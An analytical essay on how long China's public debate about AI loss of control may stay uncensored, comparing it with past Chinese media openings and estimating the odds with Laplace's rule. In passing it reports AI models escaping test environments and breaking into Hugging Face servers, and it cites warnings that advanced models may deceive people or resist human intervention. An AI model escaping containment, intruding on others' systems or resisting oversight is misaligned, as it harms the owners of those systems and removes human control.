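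Most of the Chinese people who speak about loss of control hold senior posts in official institutions. Fang is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Zeng advises international bodies and helps lead China's AI safety association with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. In 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue joined the American senator Bernie Sanders on a panel about AI as an existential threat, where Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

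Less eminent speakers have also joined the debate. On 27 November the *Qilu Evening News*, a regional newspaper in Shandong province, published *果然财经｜军事领域风险首当其冲！人类离AI失控还有多远？* (2026), a report on how far humanity is from losing control of AI. The newspaper interviewed Yu Zhuo, the head of the metaverse school at a vocational university, who said that people had in effect already handed over smart cities and roads to AI. Yu argued that once a system controls physical things, losing control of it means more than an error message on a screen.

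Company heads sound calmer. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in September whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He suggested Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel it too, but he also asked for balance. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". These plans come close to the self-acceleration that the new framework treats as a reason for vigilance, but the companies discuss them openly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and his co-authors are more cautious, warning in a paper that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

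Much of the most alarming material comes from abroad. In September, Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) retold an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for readers who knew nothing about machine learning. It compares researchers to gardeners who grow a mind in a greenhouse of data but cannot explain how it works, and it reports Pachocki's admission that no laboratory has solved how to monitor and align such systems. The same week, the *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guangming Online republished the story under a headline about a "doomsday warning", according to *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026).

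The accidents in these articles are foreign as well. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan, writing on the *Qiushi* website on 24 July, compared the two models to students who climb out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The article cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the chance of AI escaping control completely is 10% to 20%, and quotes the sceptic Yann LeCun. It concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real. It blames American policy, which it says leaves AI to the market and gives too little attention to safety.

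Chinese models have had similar accidents. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British testing environment, according to Reuters. Thorbecke attributes a similar finding to Frontier Security, an American company. But every Chinese article described here that names a company whose AI misbehaved names an American one. These articles are too few to represent the whole press, but the pattern suits editors, because a story about OpenAI supports Xi's warning without embarrassing anyone in Beijing.

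Chinese journalists are not known to have investigated what happens when a domestic laboratory's model misbehaves, or whether the company reports it. Doing so would require sources inside the companies, and China has few investigative reporters left to look for them.

### What Chinese critics call fearmongering

Thorbecke reports that in the second week of September, as Anthropic's researchers were warning of extinction, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". Officials saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The *Global Times*, which had reported the researchers' fears as news, attacked Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic.

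The newspaper could do both because Chinese officials can accept that AI may escape human control and still suspect that an American company wants to halt development while it is ahead. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic competes directly with Chinese developers and would gain if they stopped. But a proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be right, and eight months earlier Zeng had recommended in the *People's Daily* that development go more slowly.

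Zeng was speaking mainly about other countries. His interviewer had complained that some developed countries were developing AI at full speed, and Zeng replied that countries with advanced technology had the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. Fang wants limits on what an AI may do to itself, and Zhong Yan asks leading companies around the world to be prudent. None of them asks a particular Chinese company to delay a model or suggests that the government's plan to spread AI throughout the economy is moving too fast.

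Some Chinese academics reject the fear itself. Wu and Dong (2026), in *超级智能是AI领域的新"话术"吗*, argue that the AI industry and parts of the media have inflated the idea of superintelligence to win money, influence and technological dominance. Their article appeared in a university journal in early 2026, before most of the official warnings. It criticises exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated fears, so a supporter of stricter rules could agree with much of it.

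In May, the *Journal of Jishou University* published a translation of an essay by Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. Cugurullo calls uncontrollable AI a myth. He argues that the real problem is that a few powerful people control AI through undemocratic decisions, and that citizens should be able to steer its development or stop it from the start. A Chinese scholar who wrote this about Beijing's AI plans would be taking a serious risk. An academic journal could publish it as a foreign Marxist's criticism of capitalism. Few people would read it there, and those who did could apply the argument to China if they wished.

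### Campaigns against gloom

The authorities could restrict the discussion without a new rule. The CAC began a campaign against gloomy and hostile content on 22 September 2025 that was to run for two months. It covered posts, videos, live streams, comments, hashtags and trending lists, according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online*. State television's explanation of negative content was broad enough to include jokes about "bizarre bosses".

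Within a week, platforms had banned four influencers, each with tens of millions of followers. One was Zhang Xuefeng, an education consultant who told families which subjects led to jobs. Critics accused him of fuelling anxiety by describing mathematics, physics and chemistry as employment traps. Platforms had already removed several vloggers who filmed themselves living cheaply without regular work. One stayed in hostels for 400 yuan a month and ate one takeaway meal a day. His fans said he usually looked cheerful.

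The CAC followed this in 2026 with a campaign against spreading fear and anxiety. A vivid account of human extinction could easily fit that description. But a user who quotes Xi, *Qiushi* or a Nobel laureate is probably fairly safe, because punishing the quotation would look like criticizing its source. Someone who tells students that AI has made their degrees worthless, which is close to what Zhang did, has much less protection.

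Whether a warning about AI is acceptable depends heavily on who gives it. In September 2025, the month the CAC began its campaign against pessimism, it released the second version of the AI safety framework, which describes machines that might seek power and predicts a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The CAC published this as risk assessment, but a vlogger who made the same prediction could be accused of amplifying negative sentiment.

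State media have already applied the language of control to people's feelings about AI. In spring 2026 many Chinese people rushed to install OpenClaw, an AI agent, partly because they feared falling behind. *Science and Technology Daily* responded with an article headed "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". It asked companies not to exaggerate what AI could do and platforms to stop promoting posts that frightened people into using it. The complaint was fair, since some of those posts advertised expensive courses, but the headline's reasoning could also justify removing posts that express honest fears.

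The 2022 algorithm rules also require platforms to be able to adjust trending lists by hand, so a subject can lose most of its audience without anyone deleting an article.

### Jobs and the Wuhan robotaxis

Most people find losing a job to a machine easier to imagine than human extinction. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks. They ranked employment sixth in early 2024 and second two years later, almost level with misinformation. The group was too small and hand-picked to represent Chinese opinion, but several influential people in the policy community also independently told Sheehan that a dispute in Wuhan had made officials take job losses more seriously.

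Baidu, a Chinese internet company, began expanding its driverless taxis there in 2024. In late June a local taxi company published an open letter accusing technology firms of monopolising resources and snatching drivers' "rice bowls", or livelihoods. "The original intent of technology was to make life better," the company wrote, but people at the bottom could no longer earn enough to eat. The letter was mostly about ride-hailing apps, which had been taking the drivers' customers for years. A couple of weeks later a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian who was crossing illegally. The pedestrian was not seriously hurt, but the argument about stolen rice bowls became one of the most popular subjects on Chinese social media.

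Sheehan also heard a version, which he could not find online, in which drivers organised a kind of strike by repeatedly ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system was paralysed. The story may be a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed every trace of it, though Sheehan thinks so complete a removal would be unusual. He gives the story some credence because officials reacted so strongly to what was otherwise a short-lived online row, and because organised action over lost income tends to get the party's attention.

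The official response since then has mixed protection with reassurance. In its 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, the government called for assessments of AI's effect on jobs. A later national standard explained how to do these assessments, but companies are not required to carry them out. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised new policies, but it had published none by about the end of March. An arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company could not dismiss someone just because AI could now do the work. Xinhua supported the ruling, saying that a company that chooses to adopt AI must bear the risks of doing so.

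In March, the *People's Daily* tried to calm people with a commentary on why AI was not taking their jobs. It called lifelong learning and other education schemes a safety net for workers, but offered no money to those who lost their jobs. Sheehan sums up part of the government's approach as "Don't scare people and don't become a welfare state."

Job loss is riskier to discuss than loss of control because it gives people a shared grievance and someone nearby to blame. Wuhan's taxi drivers knew one another, knew which company ran the driverless cars and could interfere with the service from their phones. People who fear superintelligence have no such local target, at least until a Chinese system causes an accident. The two subjects may also become hard to separate, because a driver could cite Xi's demand that AI remain under human control to argue that cars should have human drivers.

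### What remained closed in December 2026

| Limit | AI loss of control, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The hazard itself | Open, including the possibility of human extinction |
| Local blame | Open for American companies; users attacked Baidu over jobs, but no comparable criticism of a Chinese laboratory over loss of control is known |
| Central blame | Party media blame American policy; no known article faults China's leaders for racing ahead |
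| Independent organisers | Experts speak through universities and official associations; no independent campaign is known |
| Collective action | No protest over loss of control is known; the story of a drivers' strike in Wuhan is unconfirmed |

Only the first row shows a clear opening. The others are hard to interpret, because perhaps nobody has tried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading Western AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. No similar letter to Beijing from employees of Chinese laboratories has become public. Those employees may agree with their employers or have decided that signing would be foolish.

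There is no sign yet that the authorities have begun to close this debate. DigiChina's forum, Reuters and Thorbecke all describe the official discussion without mentioning a deleted article or an order to drop the subject. They cover policy and diplomacy rather than censorship, so they could easily have missed deletions of ordinary users' posts. No published test shows what Weibo or WeChat blocks when people write about AI escaping control. The first order restricting the debate may therefore already exist, but without a date for it, we can't measure how long the opening lasted.

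On 6 December Sina was still carrying an article that asked whether superintelligence would turn against humanity, *前沿AI以后发展成超级智能，真的会反噬人类生存吗？* (数码评审团, 2026). It cites Zeng, repeats Fang's explanation of why an agent might resist human intervention, and recommends ways of shutting down dangerous systems. It says the purpose of discussing the risk is to prevent it, not to spread panic. A notice at the end says AI generated the text from public information.

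## How far the earlier cases carry over to AI

By early December 2026, no order restricting discussion of AI loss of control had become public. The earlier debates suggest what might eventually end this one, but they differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the AI debate.

### Ten openings and AI

The third column gives the days from the opening to the first known restrictive order or well-documented removal. Some early orders only steered coverage, so the table gives a later figure for firmer orders.

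| Case | Who opened it | Days to first restriction | Whom people could blame | What closed it | What policy survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | The leadership | 5 (steering), 61 (a magazine issue withheld) | Local officials, the health minister | End of the emergency, perhaps other scandals | Online case reporting, emergency rules |
| Baby formula, 2008 | A newspaper, then the health ministry | Some weeks | The company, its city, a national regulator | Orders to rely on Xinhua | Food Safety Law of 2009 |
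| Smog, from 2013 | Users, the environment ministry, party newspapers | About 395 | Factories, some local governments | No general closing | Public monitors, pollution targets |
| GM crops, from 2009 | Critics of the agriculture ministry | None known | The ministry, foreign seed companies | No general closing | Years of delay, then planting |
| "Under the Dome", 2015 | A party website and a minister | 0, removed after 6 | A weak ministry, state companies | Audience size, the Two Sessions, fear of protest | The existing pollution plan |
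| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | A party website, then scientists | 2 | He Jiankui | Three propaganda orders | Criminal and civil law on embryo editing |
| Delivery algorithms, 2020 | A magazine | None known for the coverage | The platforms | No general closing | Article 20 of the algorithm rules |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Xi Jinping | 0 (steering), 14 (Xi's order) | Wuhan and Hubei | Mounting bad news, then anger over Li Wenliang's death | The official apology to Li's family |
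| COVID-19, December 2022 | The leadership | 29 | Local officials who over-enforced the old rules | Protection of the new policy and its experts | The end of zero-COVID |
| Cooking oil, 2024 | A newspaper, then state television | About 9 | Truckers, two producers, a state company | No general closing, but key evidence removed | A compulsory standard, tanker permits |
| AI loss of control, 2026 | Xi, after years of official warnings | None known after 141 | American companies | Still open | Safety frameworks, rules for agents |

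Who opened a debate is a poor guide to how long it lasted. The leadership opened the subject of SARS and both COVID-19 debates, and restrictions followed within a month each time. Debate about smog, which ordinary users had pushed onto the agenda, went on for more than a year without any known order to restrict it.

Whether the problem was sudden or continuing seems to matter more. SARS, COVID-19 and the gene-edited babies were sudden events, and officials wanted one account of each. Smog, unsafe food and GM crops were continuing problems that people argued about for years, although censors removed particular films, videos and articles. With only ten cases, this pattern could be chance, and someone looking for a different pattern could probably find one.

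AI loss of control has so far been a continuing problem. An accident could turn it into a sudden event, and officials could then act faster than they did in 2003 or even 2015. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use AI tools to classify the sentiment of posts and recognise images.

### Why the AI debate could last

Xi's own words protect public debate about AI loss of control, but he can also end that debate, and nobody below him can use his earlier words to stop him. Food safety is an encouraging precedent, because Xi warned about it in 2013 and newspapers were still exposing unsafe food a decade later. But during the COVID-19 outbreak, he called for prompt information on 20 January 2020 and for tighter control of online media two weeks later.

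The discussion also helps Chinese diplomacy. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The next month another Chinese diplomat urged governments to be careful with military AI, according to The Straits Times. After meeting Xi in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. China's leaders would find it awkward to ban a subject at home while Xi was discussing it with Washington.

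It would be awkward but quite possible for China to discuss AI loss of control with foreigners while restricting the discussion at home. In February 2020, WeChat blocked a combination of words taken from a Foreign Ministry briefing, so a statement to foreigners does not guarantee that Chinese people may repeat it. Diplomacy can also increase hostility around a subject. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, with Matt Sheehan, 2026) traces how this nearly happened. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave this some coverage, and the government made no statement.

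On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that combined the idea of a slowdown with a plan for keeping America ahead of China. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. The Foreign Ministry and the *Global Times* attacked the essay within days. Even so, much of the coverage in China's technology and business media was fairly factual, setting out which executives favoured a slowdown and which did not. Zhuang concludes that officials were mostly responding to the attack on China and had said little about slowing down itself. This is the closest the AI debate has come to a test, and commercial media kept covering the subject after officials had condemned the best-known advocate of a slowdown.

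A third advantage is that editors can blame foreigners. Opponents of GM crops had the same advantage, and their campaign lasted for years. With AI, the advantage may not last. Thorbecke points out that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its industry is putting far more resources into agents. If agents are riskier than chatbots, she argues, Chinese ones will probably behave in worrying ways sooner or later. Chinese journalists would then have a domestic culprit to investigate, as they did with Sanlu's baby formula, but they might not get permission.

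Most of the AI debate takes place among experts, who have usually been able to keep talking after the public has had to stop. Chinese bioethicists, for example, wrote about the gene-edited babies for years. Some influential members of China's AI policy community have told Zhuang and Sheehan that they are increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and are interested in slowing development as one response. But they said this in conversation, and an argument that continues only among specialists may be of little use to anyone else.

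The same experts and companies also help to write the rules on what AI may say. The China Media Project examined "AI safety" standards that the CAC, the internet regulator, released in 2025. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a pledge on AI safety contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Western researchers. People in this position can influence policy from inside, but they are unlikely to defend a blogger whose post about AI has been taken down.

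Finally, no victims' group has yet formed over AI loss of control, so the police have no group to break up, as they did when Zhao Lianhai brought together the parents of poisoned babies. If censors mainly want to prevent crowds, they have little reason to intervene. But no victims had organised over the gene-edited babies either, and the authorities restricted that subject within two days.

### Why it could be shorter or narrower

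The state is promoting AI, whereas it did not produce smog or tainted milk on purpose. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Sheehan as saying that AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about". A column in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that the more Xi signals the importance of embracing AI, the less likely people are to question it publicly. It found only a few cautious voices, including a scientist who wanted more substantial research and fewer flattering headlines. A year later, party journals were printing warnings about human extinction. The column's reasoning still holds, because those writers were following Xi's signals too, but it suggests the criticism could disappear as quickly as it came.

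The GM debate shows that a government can promote a technology and tolerate its critics, at least while leaders are undecided about how fast to go. They may be undecided about advanced AI. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every development into a story about machines that match human intelligence, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without having settled on that conclusion. On 23 October 2026 the State Council issued guidelines asking local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast they introduce AI where many people's jobs depend on manual or routine work. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says that no body with this much authority had asked so unequivocally for slower adoption before. The guidelines still strongly favour spreading AI through the economy, so a writer can now cite the government to argue for delay, but probably not for stopping.

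Chinese AI companies are also national champions, which makes them harder to criticise than a dairy or a trucking firm. The Central Cyberspace Administration's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign* (2026) launched a two-month campaign against "malicious hyping" of information about businesses. Even an accurate article accusing a Chinese laboratory of hiding a dangerous test could attract that charge.

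Companies that officials champion can lose their protection, however. Officials praised the internet platforms for years before cracking down on them in 2020, and something similar has since happened to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that state media described the companion business as entering a "golden period". Then Shanghai authorities publicly disciplined one platform, Dream Island, because its bots had produced sexual content harmful to minors. State media began to discuss protecting children, courts took up related cases, and in 2026 regulators limited how minors could use these services. Officials may be more patient with the companies building China's most capable models, which matter more than companion apps to competition with America.

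Fear of AI is hardest to contain when it becomes fear for jobs. In a survey the *People's Daily* reported in 2025, about 72% of young respondents were worried about finding good work and about AI's effect on it. According to ChinaTalk, nearly 80% of those interviewed by Tencent's research institute feared that AI would devalue their skills. These people know one another from offices and classrooms, and they have few approved ways to act together. China's roughly 300 million union members all belong to one state-run federation. When workers in Shenzhen tried to form an independent union in 2018, the authorities jailed some of those involved.

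A person who says that humans must stay in control of AI may therefore be talking about layoffs, and a censor may not try to distinguish that from a warning about loss of control. The CAC already treats AI and discontent as related problems. Jiang (2026) reported in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* that the CAC's month-long campaign before the 2026 Spring Festival targeted AI misuse, misinformation and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments".

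But people can now talk about jobs more freely than a few years ago. Xinhua once compared opponents of driverless cars to knitters who smashed machines. As complaints continued, state outlets began to treat worry about jobs as a legitimate problem for the government. A Hangzhou court joined the Beijing arbitrator in rejecting dismissals based only on AI. Economists openly warn of a spiral in which companies replace workers, the workers spend less, and weak sales push companies to replace more workers. Farquharson found social media users complaining that the new jobs training AI were badly paid and that employers did not value the certificates.

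The October guidelines contain 18 tasks, including a monitoring and early-warning system for job losses, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). AI's effect on jobs looks like it is becoming a permanent subject of public debate, as food safety did after 2008. Fear of collective action can even make officials more responsive. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of queries, compared with 22% in the United States. If people come to see job losses and loss of control as one issue, the authorities would most likely target organisers and the angriest posts, and general discussion could continue.

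### What Laplace's rule gives, and why it misleads

It is tempting to turn the precedents into a probability. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for predicting the next event in a series. Suppose each opening has the same unknown chance *p* of closing to independent voices, and that before looking at any cases we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If all *n* known cases closed, the chance that the next one will close is

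(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The formula is the average of *p* over all its possible values, with each value weighted by *pⁿ*, the probability of *n* closings in a row. That average is the integral of *pⁿ⁺¹* divided by the integral of *pⁿ*, or 1/(*n* + 2) divided by 1/(*n* + 1). The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary closing and one imaginary survival to the record, which keeps a short run of closings from producing a certainty.

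Someone who remembered only the famous reversals might list SARS, the baby formula, "Under the Dome", the gene-edited babies and the two COVID-19 openings. All six debates closed, if the suspensions of January 2023 count as a closing. Based on this list, with *n* = 6, the chance that the AI debate will close is 7/8 (87.5%).

That list leaves out the four openings in the table that never had a general closing. When only *k* of *n* cases closed, the rule becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so six closings in ten cases give 7/12, or 58%. The table itself lists well-known disputes, which often become well known because censors intervened. Researchers archive deletion orders and reporters write about banned films, but an opening that officials leave alone produces neither. If the table missed ten quiet openings that stayed open, the figure would be 7/22, or 32%. Changing which past cases we count therefore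 lowers the estimate from 88% to 32% without any new evidence about AI.

The cases are not independent either. "Under the Dome" was part of the argument about smog, and the two COVID-19 openings concerned the same epidemic and the same leadership. Officials also remember what happened last time. If the six closings contain only as much information as four independent ones, Laplace's figure falls only slightly, to 5/6, but the estimate is less certain. There is then a one in 20 chance that *p* is below about 55%, compared with about 65% for six independent closings.

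The rule also counts a debate that closes after two days the same as one that closes after 20 years. In each of the six cases that closed, the first firm restriction came within about nine weeks. If the AI debate belonged with those six, we would expect to have seen a restriction by 5 December 2026, 20 weeks after Xi's speech. One may exist without having leaked, since few directives do these days, but the delay is still some evidence that AI belongs with the slower cases.

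### Domestic violence, a subject that stayed open

Domestic violence is a good example of a quiet opening, the kind that is easy to overlook. Many Chinese officials and families used to treat it as a private matter. In 2011 Kim Lee, the American wife of the celebrity English teacher Li Yang, posted photographs of her injuries on Weibo, and the case became national news. A Beijing court granted her a divorce on grounds of abuse in 2013, and China's first national law against domestic violence took effect in March 2016. In 2020 a Tibetan video blogger, Lhamo, died after her former husband set her on fire, and people again publicly debated whether the police were enforcing the law.

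This debate has no known closing date, but it had limits. In March 2015 police detained five feminists who had planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment, some of whom had earlier campaigned against domestic violence. Discussion of the subject continued after its organisers were detained, as discussion of food safety had continued after Zhao was imprisoned.

Domestic violence also differs importantly from AI because the culprit is usually a husband, on whom no national plan depends, or at worst a police station that ignored a complaint. The long public debate about domestic violence shows that some openings last, which is enough to undermine the 87.5% figure. But it gives little reason to expect that debate about AI will last too, since the leadership wants AI in every industry.

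### What specialists have predicted

No scholar of Chinese media or AI policy seems to have published a forecast of how long the discussion of loss of control will stay open, but specialists have made some related predictions that bear on the question.

According to Zhuang, Chinese technologists and policy advisers are generally sceptical of a slowdown, which leaves more room for argument than rejection would. Many doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown would work. People can keep discussing these doubts without challenging the government.

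Sheehan expects rules to develop through repeated attempts. Chinese regulators often start with a general requirement and revise it over several years to make it more precise. A 2021 regulation first required labels for AI-generated content, but officials hardly enforced it, and the detailed requirements were not complete until autumn 2025. Sheehan sees the same process beginning with assessments of AI's effect on jobs. If loss of control follows this path, officials and engineers will work on it for years, regardless of what newspapers are allowed to print about it.

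Other predictions concern what Chinese companies will come to believe. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can borrow American work on alignment and security. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, and warns that the range of respectable opinion can shift quickly. A company that expected to build superintelligence would have more to say about the danger, but a public argument about it could also do the company more harm.

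### How well analogies predict

Research on forecasting gives some support to comparing cases systematically. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied only on their judgement were right 32% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time, according to innovations-report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which describes a companion study by the same researchers.

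Other experts followed a fixed procedure in which they listed similar past cases, rated how closely each resembled the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers, so the experts could not set the analogies aside and follow a hunch. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. The figure was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

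The method clearly improved the forecasts, but more than half were still wrong. The 60% may also partly reflect who the experts were, since someone with first-hand experience of a similar conflict might have done better with any method. And those conflicts ended in a decision that someone could look up, whereas a debate in China can close on one platform, or to one group of people, and stay open elsewhere.

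For AI, the procedure would give most weight to the dispute over GM food. As with AI, the state wanted the technology, foreign companies could be blamed, the leadership had not decided how fast to move, and no crowd had gathered. That debate was never closed, as far as is known. The main difference is that the loudest critic of GM food was a television presenter, while most of the people warning about AI work for official institutions.

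The case of the gene-edited babies would be the second-closest analogy to AI. It also involved a science the state was promoting, and experts led the criticism, but it began with one Chinese scientist's act and embarrassed the country abroad. The case would become the closer analogy if a Chinese model caused serious harm outside a test. The first restriction in that case came after two days.
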